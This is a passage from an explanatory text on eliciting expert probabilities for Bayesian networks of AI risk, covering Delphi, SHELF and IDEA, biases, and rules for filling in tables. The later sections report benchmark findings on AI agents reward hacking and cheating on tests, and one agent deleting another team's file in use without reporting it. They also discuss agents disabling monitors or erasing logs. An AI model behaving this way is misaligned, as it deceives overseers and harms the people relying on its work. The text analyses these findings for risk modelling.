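In the *Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (SHELF), a trained facilitator brings together a small group of experts. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median and usually quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves. The experts discuss them and agree on a single distribution, which should represent what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions, because they only need to agree on how far each argument would persuade that observer.

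*IDEA* stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and answer it alone, see one another's anonymous answers, and then discuss them openly to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question differently. Each expert then gives a second estimate privately, and the analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging. Murray and colleagues, who describe IDEA as a modified Delphi, chose it for their models of AI risk because there is so little historical data.

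| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts see after their private estimates | A summary of numbers and reasons, without names | A curve for each expert | Each expert's numbers and reasons, without names |
| How they discuss | In writing, through the facilitator | In a workshop | Openly, in person or online |
| Is consensus the aim? | Often, though some versions look for conflicts of opinion | Yes, on the observer's view | No |
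| Main cost | Typically three to four months for three rounds | A skilled facilitator and often a day or more of everyone's time | Two rounds of estimates and a discussion |

Delphi is the easiest of the three to run with hundreds of people. A SHELF workshop is hard to run for every entry in a large network, so it is best kept for the few entries that affect the result most. Delphi and IDEA are better if the analyst wants to study the disagreement afterwards, because they end with a separate answer from each expert.

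### The four questions in IDEA

Suppose an expert answers the question about the 100 hurried developers in IDEA's format.

1. What is the lowest the number could plausibly be? 5.
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be? 25.
3. What is your best guess? 10.
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? 60%.

Another expert may have given an interval with 80% confidence, so the analyst stretches both to a common level, such as 90%. Since 90 is 1.5 times 60, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 1.5:

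lower bound = 10% − 1.5 × (10% − 5%) = 2.5%

upper bound = 10% + 1.5 × (25% − 10%) = 32.5%

The best guess stays at 10%. The linear stretch is only a convention, and it works badly near zero. If the expert's lowest value had been 3%, the stretched bound would be −0.5%, and the analyst would have to cut it off at zero. Stretching the log odds instead keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and with the original answers it gives an interval from 3.5% to 36.6%. The expert did not choose between the two versions, so an analyst whose conclusion depends on the difference should ask the expert to choose.

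The fourth question only makes sense for something that could in principle be counted or measured. A takeover by 2029 will either happen or not, so the outcome can't lie "between 5% and 25%". For single events, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses only the first three questions.

### Four ways in which estimates go wrong

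IDEA puts the best guess third because of *anchoring*, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a numbered wheel and then had subjects estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring also affects judgements about catastrophes. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989), Plous found that people gave lower probabilities of nuclear war after considering whether the chance was above or below 1% than after considering a figure of 90% or more.

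An expert who starts with a best guess may anchor on it and set the bounds too close. Analysts can reduce anchoring by keeping unnecessary numbers out of the briefing. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, left the percentage of GDP to spend on safety out of one scenario because they feared that experts would anchor on it. Asking experts for reasons against a number also helps. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that a suggested price influenced car experts less when they first had to give reasons against it. Experts can also anchor on the summary they receive between rounds, which is a good reason to send the arguments along with the average.

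*Availability* is the tendency to judge events as likelier when examples come to mind easily. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated those from quiet ones such as diabetes. A recent, vivid AI incident could similarly inflate experts' estimates. Availability also affects how people judge causes they aren't shown. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When several major branches were removed, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems", and experienced mechanics did little better. An expert looking at a network of AI risk may likewise underestimate the routes it omits. It is sensible to ask experts for past frequencies and for other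 routes to the same harm, since the mechanics' results suggest that expertise alone won't correct for omissions.

*Overconfidence* makes intervals too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked for intervals that should have missed the truth only 2% of the time. The intervals missed it about 40% of the time, and still more than 20% of the time after feedback. IDEA's fourth question is meant to reduce this overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), compared it with the common practice of fixing the confidence level and asking for a matching interval. Experts were less overconfident, but still overconfident, when they chose their own bounds and then said how confident they were.

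Very small probabilities are a different problem, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) includes a survey of the public about human extinction. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with some familiar rare events for comparison, typically gave less than one in a million. Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth, but a change of format should not move a well-founded belief by a factor of more than ten thousand. A network can help by replacing one tiny probability with several larger ones. For example, five steps that each have a 10% probability, given the steps before them, multiply to 1 in 100,000, and people have some experience with probabilities of 10%.

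### How accurate the procedures have been

Older evidence favours Delphi over both averaging separate estimates and ordinary group discussion. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi was more accurate than averaging in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than group discussion in five, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

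The most detailed public test of IDEA is probably *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The team randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups. Working remotely, the participants estimated 14 quantities about the reef's future, and the researchers scored the estimates once the real values were known. The groups' averages almost always scored better than individual estimates, and discussion improved both, partly by clarifying what the questions meant.

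A later project used a version of IDEA to predict which findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. In *Predicting Reliability through Structured Expert Elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report that the predictions were correct for 84% of the findings in a validation study. SHELF has had fewer tests of this kind.

These results are a good reason to prefer a structured procedure to a meeting or a single expert. They are much weaker evidence about how accurate the probabilities for a rogue AI system will be. Coral reefs and psychology experiments have long records, and the researchers could check the answers fairly soon. If a whole panel is wrong about how AI will develop, averaging and discussion may not correct the error.

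### Asking 272 experts about 24 risks

The largest recent exercise of this kind in AI is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

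They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for the average | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
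| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, although none fell below 5%. The intervals in the table show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. The range of opinion was much wider than these intervals, since the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophes.

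The averages may also be too high. The team chose people who know about AI risks over people with a record of accurate forecasting, and cites research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People worried about AI may also have been more eager to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but most of the difference from the team's averages could come from how catastrophe was defined, because one tournament's definition required 800 million deaths.

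Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. One expert raised the scores for competitive dynamics after reading arguments that traced severe harms back to companies cutting corners on safety. Another changed education from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of interacting AI systems. A third kept an earlier judgement about environmental harm. We can't tell from the published averages how typical these experts were, or how far the exchange of reasons moved the panel. The questionnaire also came with each expert's previous answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easier to leave those answers unchanged.

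### What end results leave hidden

Averaging an expert's probabilities for the five severity levels into one score loses information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, gives an example in which levels 1 to 5 get 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so the expected severity is 2.55. An expert who gave 45% to level 2 and 55% to level 3 would get the same score but assign no probability to a catastrophe. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both scored 3.49, although their probabilities of catastrophe differed by about five percentage points.

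The 24 probabilities also can't be combined into an overall risk, because the experts did not estimate their joint probability. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks were largely different descriptions of the same few disasters, it might be little more than 21.5%, the highest probability for any single risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against adding the risks up.

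The risks overlap partly because some cause others. Governance failure and competitive dynamics are on the same list as weapons and cyberattacks, but in a network they would be parents of other nodes. Without a diagram, each expert had to decide how to score them. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences belonged under other risks. These two experts may not have disagreed about what is likely to happen.

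Experts who give the same answer can also have different reasons for it. In the four-event network, severe harm had a probability of 5.25%, based on 25% for a misaligned deployment, 42% for safeguards failing after one, and 50% for harm if both happen. An expert who puts these steps at 10.5%, 50% and 100% also gets 5.25%. If investigators then discover that a developer has deployed a misaligned system, the network's estimate rises to 21% and the expert's to 50%. A survey that asked only about severe harm would have missed this difference.

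Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have imagined different pathways to the same level of harm. They kept the categories broad because splitting them would have multiplied the work. Each risk already required up to 38 entries: five levels of harm in two scenarios, the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors.

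## Filling in conditional probabilities with few questions

A single node in a Bayesian network can require far more numbers than the survey by Saeri and colleagues asked for on each risk. A yes-or-no node with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, which is four for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The probability table grows even faster when nodes have more than two states. If a node and its two parents all have five levels, from "very low" to "very high", the table has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries.

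A Dutch team ran into this problem in the 1990s with a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The network needed almost 3,000 probabilities, according to *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013). Patient records and published studies supplied hardly any of them, so the team had to rely on the judgement of two cancer specialists. The team spent over a year, on and off, trying standard ways of questioning them, without success.

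### Why conditional questions are difficult

To answer a conditional question, experts must imagine a situation and judge what would follow from it, which is hard when the situation is rare. The Dutch doctors could not picture 100 patients with the same unusual tumour. AI experts may have similar trouble picturing 100 developers that have all deployed a misaligned system.

Experts who are new to the notation also easily confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A), as Renooij (2001) warns in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*. In the four-event network, a developer under competitive pressure has a 40% probability of deploying a misaligned system, while a developer that has deployed one has an 80% probability of having been under pressure. An expert who confuses the two will enter 80% instead of 40%, which raises the probability of severe harm from 5.25% to 10.25%.

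Published evidence can encourage this mistake. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) point out in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* that medical studies often report how many patients with a disease have a symptom, but not how many people without the disease have it. A review of AI incidents might similarly report how many of the companies involved had rushed their testing. The table needs the share of rushed companies that had an incident, which also requires counting the companies that rushed and had no incident.

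### Noisy-OR

The *noisy-OR* rule is a shortcut for an effect that any one of several causes can produce. Suppose the effect is the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it. The possible causes are a bribed employee, an unpatched software flaw and a compromised supplier. An expert judges that these causes, when present, bring about a theft within a year with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The expert also assigns a probability of 0.02, called the *leak*, to a theft from any cause the diagram omits.

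If all three causes are present, there is no theft only if each of them fails to bring one about and the leak does too. If they succeed or fail independently, the probabilities of failure multiply:

P(no theft) = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.494.

The probability of theft is therefore 50.6%. Adding the four numbers would give 62%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which more than one cause would have succeeded. The general rule is

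P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × the product of (1 − *p*) over the causes present,

where *p* is each cause's own probability of producing the effect. To fill in another row, the analyst drops the absent causes. With only the bribed employee and the software flaw, the result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 45.1%. Four numbers thus fill a table of eight rows, and with ten causes, eleven numbers replace 1,024.

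The analyst has to word the question carefully. The calculation above treats the leak as one more cause, as *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013) suggests. But the expert may have meant that 30% is the total probability of theft when the bribed employee is the only listed cause present, which already includes the leak. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) corrects for this by dividing each cause's probability of failure by 0.98, which lowers the answer from 50.6% to 47.5%.

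A more serious problem arises when the causes do not act independently. Suppose a company screens requests to its AI model with two filters, each of which catches 90% of attacks. The filters are the causes, and the effect is that the company catches the attack. Noisy-OR implies that 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. But if both filters use the same language model, some tricks will fool both of them. If 5% of attacks use such a trick, and each filter independently misses 1 in 19 of the other attacks, each filter still catches 90% overall, but 5.3% of attacks get past both. The analyst can fix this by adding a node for the shared weakness. Henrion recommends looking for such a hidden variable whenever an assumption of independence fails.

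Noisy-OR also fails when causes produce an effect only in combination. In the four-event network, neither a misaligned system nor a failure of safeguards causes severe harm alone, so the expert would enter zero for each. Noisy-OR would then give severe harm a probability of zero when both occur, although the table gives 50%. The noisy-AND rule suits effects that require all of their causes.

### Ranked nodes

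Jackson and colleagues note that yes-or-no nodes can omit partial successes, so an analyst may prefer nodes with several ordered levels. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Caballero, describes a shortcut for filling in such nodes. The method places the levels on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. With five levels, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. Experts give each parent a weight, choose a rule for combining the parents, such as a weighted average, and state how much uncertainty remains. Software then centres a bell curve on the combined value, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and calculates each level's probability from the share of the curve that falls within it.

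For example, suppose the quality of a safety audit depends on the auditors' skill and their access to the AI system, and skill counts three times as much. Auditors with very high skill and very low access score about 0.9 and 0.1, the midpoints of those levels. The weighted average is

(3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.7.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the audit's quality is "high" is about 68%, and the probabilities of "medium" and "very high" are about 16% each.

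An expert may object that skilled auditors can do little without access. The method also offers a weighted minimum, which stays close to the value of the weakest parent. With a weight of 10 on each parent, the same auditors score (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 11 = 0.17, and the audit's quality is most likely "very low". The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the exact weights.

The method assumes that increasing a parent's value always pushes the result in the same direction, that the curve in each row has a single peak, and usually that the curves are equally wide. The effect of workload on concentration violates the first assumption, because too much or too little work can harm concentration. Fenton and colleagues would regroup such a parent's states as "normal" and "abnormal".

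Ranked nodes can save a lot of time. In one software project, three experts had needed a full day to fill in a table of 125 entries by hand. With ranked nodes, they needed 30 minutes, because they only had to agree on the rule, two weights and the amount of uncertainty.

### Interpolation

*Interpolation* means asking about extreme cases and calculating the rows in between. Suppose an expert thinks that safeguards fail 10% of the time at a developer with plenty of time and experienced staff, and 60% of the time at one with neither. The expert attributes 60% of this difference to time and 40% to experience. The other two rows follow:

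- short of time, experienced staff: 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%
- plenty of time, inexperienced staff: 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 30%

With ten yes-or-no parents, the expert would give two probabilities and ten weights instead of 1,024 probabilities. The method is only accurate if each parent adds a fixed amount to the probability, whatever the states of the others. If inexperience only matters when people are in a hurry, for example, this condition fails, and the second row should be 10%, not 30%.

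*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes the *weighted sum algorithm*, which can use more than the two extremes. Experts pick combinations of parents' states that are easier to imagine because they naturally go together, and give the node's probabilities for each combination. The algorithm fills in the remaining rows with weighted averages. For a three-level node with two three-level parents, this can reduce the entries experts supply from 27 to 15.

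### How the shortcuts compare with full tables

In the 1980s, Henrion and a plant pathologist built a network for diagnosing root diseases in apple trees, and Henrion tested noisy-OR on it. The pathologist had already filled in the tables directly. He had put the probability of late-season growth at 0.9 after late pruning and a warm autumn, and noisy-OR gave 0.91. For another symptom, the rule needed 5 numbers instead of 18, and no entry differed from the pathologist's by more than 0.15. Fenton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which experts did better estimating the few numbers for noisy-OR than estimating a complete table. However, the relationship in that experiment followed the noisy-OR rule, and an analyst of AI risk can't assume that the relationships in their network do.

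Fenton and colleagues' evidence for ranked nodes comes mostly from their own commercial projects, and two of them work for the company behind the software. They acknowledge that their case study is not a rigorous validation. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent comparison. It applied ranked nodes and the weighted sum algorithm to two networks at a Brazilian software laboratory, one for choosing app features and one for choosing screen designs. The weighted sum algorithm matched the experts' expectations in 13 of 15 test scenarios, while ranked nodes matched them in 8.

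Both methods ranked the options that the laboratory's teams had chosen near the top, but their probabilities often differed greatly. For one screen design, the weighted sum algorithm gave a 20% probability of high value, while ranked nodes gave 89%. A rough shortcut may therefore be good enough for ranking safety measures, but the probability of a catastrophe could depend heavily on which shortcut the analyst chose. The study covered only one organisation and measured agreement with experts rather than accuracy, but the difference is still a good reason to elicit a few of the calculated rows directly and see whether the expert accepts them. Perkusich and colleagues think that networks still need such scrutiny when language models supply the numbers.

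### Quick answers and partial answers

Analysts can also keep the full table and make each question easier. The Dutch team eventually replaced mathematical notation with short descriptions of patients. Beside each description they printed a scale marked with numbers and words, including "probable" near 85%, "fifty-fifty" at 50% and "improbable" near 15%. The doctors then gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, although the team spent about ten hours preparing for each interview.

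The doctors read "improbable" as 5% or less, because oncologists rarely tell patients that anything is "impossible". The numbers on the scale let them mark the probability they meant. With these rough estimates, the tested part of the network gave the correct cancer stage for 61% of 155 patients. Such a scale is less suitable for many AI risks, because nobody can mark the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 on it.

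The doctors also came up with their own shortcut, describing patients with one type of tumour as "10% worse off" than those with another. The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each level of severity move up to the next. If four levels of harm, from least to most severe, have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the row for the worse case becomes 36%, 31%, 21% and 12%.

Some experts are reluctant to give numbers but are sure that one event makes another more likely. Druzdzel and van der Gaag turn such statements into inequalities. A computer generates random sets of probabilities for the network, discards those that violate an inequality, and shows how the remaining values for each table entry are distributed. Suppose an expert says only that safeguards fail at least as often with competitive pressure as without it. The remaining probabilities of failure average 67% with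 pressure and 33% without. These exact numbers come from the method's assumption that all the sets were equally likely to begin with, so the analyst should treat them as a starting point for more questions.

### Checks to run while the expert is present

A network can calculate answers to questions that the analyst has not yet asked the expert. The analyst can then ask some of these questions and compare the expert's answers with the network's, preferably in the same session, while the expert still remembers the reasons for each number.

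One way to check the tables is to ask the expert for the overall probability of an event. The tables in the four-event network imply that safeguards fail 30% of the time. Suppose the expert, asked directly, says 15%. For the table entries (50% with competitive pressure and 10% without it) to give that result, the probability of competitive pressure would have to be 12.5%, not 50%. The expert can then decide which number to change. This check would also have exposed the conflict between 80% and 56% in the earlier example about building AGI.

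The analyst can also ask for a conditional probability in reverse, such as how many of every 100 developers that deployed a misaligned system were under intense pressure. The expert's tables imply 80. An answer of 50 would match the share among developers in general, which would mean that pressure has no effect on such deployments. In the expert's table, however, pressure raises their probability from 10% to 40%.

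Experts can find violated orderings most easily when they see related rows side by side, as Renooij recommends. Fenton and colleagues describe a telecoms company whose engineers filled in a table of 125 entries by hand. In their table, when testing staff were of medium quality, improving the testing process from "low" to "high" reduced the most likely test effectiveness from "high" to "medium". The engineers had gone back to earlier entries to keep the table consistent, but this often made it worse.

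When two answers conflict, Druzdzel and van der Gaag suggest revising the less robust one. They consider statements about order or direction generally more reliable than exact numbers. Sometimes the expert's overall impression is the weaker answer. Henrion's plant pathologist had expected considerably more benefit from a fungicide than the network calculated, and he changed his mind after going through its reasoning in detail. But an expert may also be relying on knowledge missing from the network, and an analyst who only adjusts the numbers until they agree could miss an arrow that belongs in the diagram.

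## Giving reasons for a prior

An expert's numbers can pass all these consistency checks even if the expert has no reasons for them. In the four-event network, a developer under competitive pressure had a 40% probability of deploying a misaligned system. If the expert had said 0.4% and adjusted the other answers to match, they would still have passed. Someone who asks why the number is 40% wants a reason beyond consistency, and philosophers of probability disagree about whether any such reason exists.

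### Subjective and objective Bayesians

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that the only rule for degrees of belief is coherence, which means avoiding sets of bets that are certain to lose money. He treated a degree of belief as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. For example, someone who gives a safeguard a 30% chance of failing and an 80% chance of working would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it works. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents. Beliefs can lead to a guaranteed loss like this only if they violate the laws of probability. The American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starting from rules for consistent choices. Neither argument gives a reason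 to prefer a prior of 40% to one of 0.4%.

*Subjective Bayesians* accept this result. They point out that two people with very different priors will end up close together if they update on the same long series of observations, as long as neither prior is exactly 0 or 1. This is reassuring for an insurer with thousands of claims a year. There is no such series for loss of control over AI, so the prior strongly influences the final probability.

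*Objective Bayesians* add rules that are meant to lead people with the same information to the same prior. One rule is to match known frequencies. If someone knows only that 5% of releases similar to a given one fail, they should give that release a 5% chance of failing. Another rule is to spread probability as evenly as the information allows, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed into the principle of *maximum entropy*. Jaynes gave the example of a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have that average, and the most even of them gives a six a probability of about 35% and a one about 5%.

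Philosophers still dispute whether two rational people with the same evidence may hold different priors, but an analyst can ask for reasons without settling the matter. Subjective Bayesians also defend their priors with data and arguments, though they deny that these reasons must single out one number.

### Indifference and the list of possibilities

The simplest way to spread probability evenly is the *principle of indifference*, which gives all possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a lottery, where the tickets are alike, but badly when the analyst has to decide what counts as one possibility.

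Suppose an analyst knows nothing about whether a company's safeguards would catch a misaligned system, and so gives every possible state the same probability. With two states, "work" and "fail", each gets 1/2. A colleague then splits failure into three states: the monitoring misses the system, the staff ignore the alert, or the system disables the monitoring. Each of the four states now gets 1/4, so the probability of failure rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although nobody has learned anything about the safeguards. In the four-event network, using 3/4 instead of 1/2 for both rows of the safeguards table raises the probability of severe harm from 6.25% to 9.4%.

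Continuous quantities have the same problem. An analyst might claim to know only that the yearly probability of some failure lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1. Either of two priors could be presented as expressing this ignorance. Spreading belief evenly over the probability itself gives an average of 50%. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gets as much weight as the range from 1 in 10 to 1, gives 11%.

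People tend to follow the principle even if they have never heard of it. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split across whatever categories the analyst happens to list. It is therefore worth dividing a node's states in a second way and checking whether the expert's probability for the same outcome changes.

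### Counting past events

A record of past events is usually a more persuasive reason. If investigators had examined 50 rushed releases and found 5 misaligned systems, 10% would be a natural starting point for the next one. This requires counting both the events and the opportunities for them, under conditions similar to those in the node.

Public collections of AI incidents supply only the first count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 user-reported incidents from places such as GitHub and Hacker News. An automated classifier labels 217 of them, or 6.0%, as *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass a check. That 6% is a share of reports and shouldn't be used as the probability that an AI agent cheats, because nobody knows how many runs produced no report. The reports are also unverified, according to the site.

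Another mistake is to infer that something never happens because a collection of incidents contains no example of it. None of the cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, involves an agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. But METR selected the cases, leaving out some of the cheating attempts from its own evaluations, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to end up in any collection. Incident collections are better for showing that something can happen, and for finding routes to harm that a diagram omits, than for estimating frequencies.

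Even a proper count of zero failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If 100 comparable deployments pass without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%, since a rate that high would produce no failures in 100 deployments about 5% of the time.

### Choosing a reference class

Every case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome usually differs between them. The logician John Venn discussed this difficulty, now known as the *reference class problem*, in the 1860s.

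Suppose an analyst wants the probability that next year brings the first AI catastrophe with over a million deaths. Laplace's *rule of succession*, which starts from indifference over all possible yearly rates, sets the probability at

(past events + 1) / (years observed + 2).

AI research became a field in 1956, and 70 years without such a catastrophe give 1/72, or 1.4%. Counting only the four years since the release of ChatGPT gives 1/6, or 17%. The longer period includes decades in which no AI system could have killed a million people. The shorter one has so little data that the answer comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption of a 50% chance in the first year.

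A narrower reference class is more relevant but has fewer members, and no formula determines how narrow the class should be. The analyst can at least choose the class before looking up its frequency, then try one or two others that a critic might prefer. Updates also change how AI systems behave, so past failures may come from a system that has since changed. This is one reason Wisakanto and colleagues consider standard calculations of the average time between failures insufficient.

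### From a test result to a node

A tester knows how many times something could have gone wrong, which a collection of incidents doesn't show. Jackson and colleagues therefore propose benchmarks, attack exercises and other evaluations as the empirical basis for a network's probabilities.

The AI security company Gray Swan released such results in December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents built on 20 AI models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted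 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

None of these scores fits the node for deploying a misaligned system, because that node needs a share of developers and Gray Swan measured shares of runs. Cheating on a build task is also much milder than disabling one's own monitoring.

Even a node about cheating needs a unit. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and has 100 independent opportunities, the probability that it cheats at least once is

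1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%.

Gray Swan makes a similar point in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, saying that agents have such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate leads to frequent dishonesty. But the runs may not be independent. An agent that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, also scores 0.8%. A company using that agent might see it cheat in anywhere from none to 20% of runs, depending on how much of the company's work resembles that scenario.

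The prior for a node about deployed agents in general also depends on how much people use each model. If GPT-6.2 Astra handled 80% of all runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash the other 20%, the average would be 13.2%. A node dated 2030 concerns models that do not exist yet, and extrapolating to them is risky. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor Opus 5.5 only 4.1%, but Google's Gemini 4 models, all of them recent, range from 8.0% to 19.5%.

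The conditions of the test can matter as much as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A rate for agents working alone is therefore a poor prior for agents that share their work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varies another condition by linking tasks into chains, which makes the test more suitable for a node about agents on long assignments.

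Testers can also miss some of the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. A test can also overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work if the test offers more temptation to cheat.

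Gray Swan's 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 is thus a reasonable starting point for a narrow node, such as whether an agent built on that model, working alone, cheats when a task offers a shortcut. For the node about misaligned systems, a test score is better used as evidence than as a starting point. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later became more seriously misaligned. An analyst who finds this convincing can add a node for the test result, with an arrow to it from the node for the deployment of a misaligned system.

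Suppose that 60% of misaligned systems would cheat in more than a tenth of runs, and that 20% of other systems would. For a developer under pressure, whose system had a 40% probability of being misaligned, a bad result raises this probability to

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 67%,

and a good result lowers it to 25%. The 60% and the 20% are made up here, and in a real network they would need reasons of their own.

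### Arguing from causes

When experts have no records or tests, they have to argue from mechanisms. Gray Swan traces reward hacking to training. If the reward depends only on a check, a model may pick up ways to satisfy the check that leave the real work undone. This is a good reason to expect some cheating, and more of it where the checks are easy to fool, but it gives little support for any particular number, since it is compatible with both 0.8% and 62.8%.

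An analyst can get closer to a number by splitting the mechanism into quantities. The four-event network puts misaligned deployments at 10% without competitive pressure and 40% with it. Suppose half of all new systems are misaligned before testing, and developers release only the systems that pass. Careful testing that catches 80% of the misaligned ones lets through

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

For the probability of a misaligned deployment under pressure to be 40%, rushed testing would have to catch only 20% of misaligned systems. A critic may find such a steep drop hard to believe. If rushed testing still catches 60% of them, that probability falls to 20%, and the probability of severe harm falls from 5.25% to 2.75%. The causal argument turns a vague doubt about the 40% into a question about testing that somebody could study, though it proves neither number.

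Causal arguments mislead most easily when every mechanism they cite points in the same direction. Competitive pressure may shorten the tests, but it may also lead a developer to release a smaller system sooner, with less ability to do harm. Asking for reasons against a number helps guard against one-sided arguments, takes little effort and also reduces anchoring. Sometimes assessors can justify an arrow in the network but not a number for it. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for this by letting assessors describe a very uncertain step in words, as long as they document the reasoning.

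### Borrowing somebody else's number

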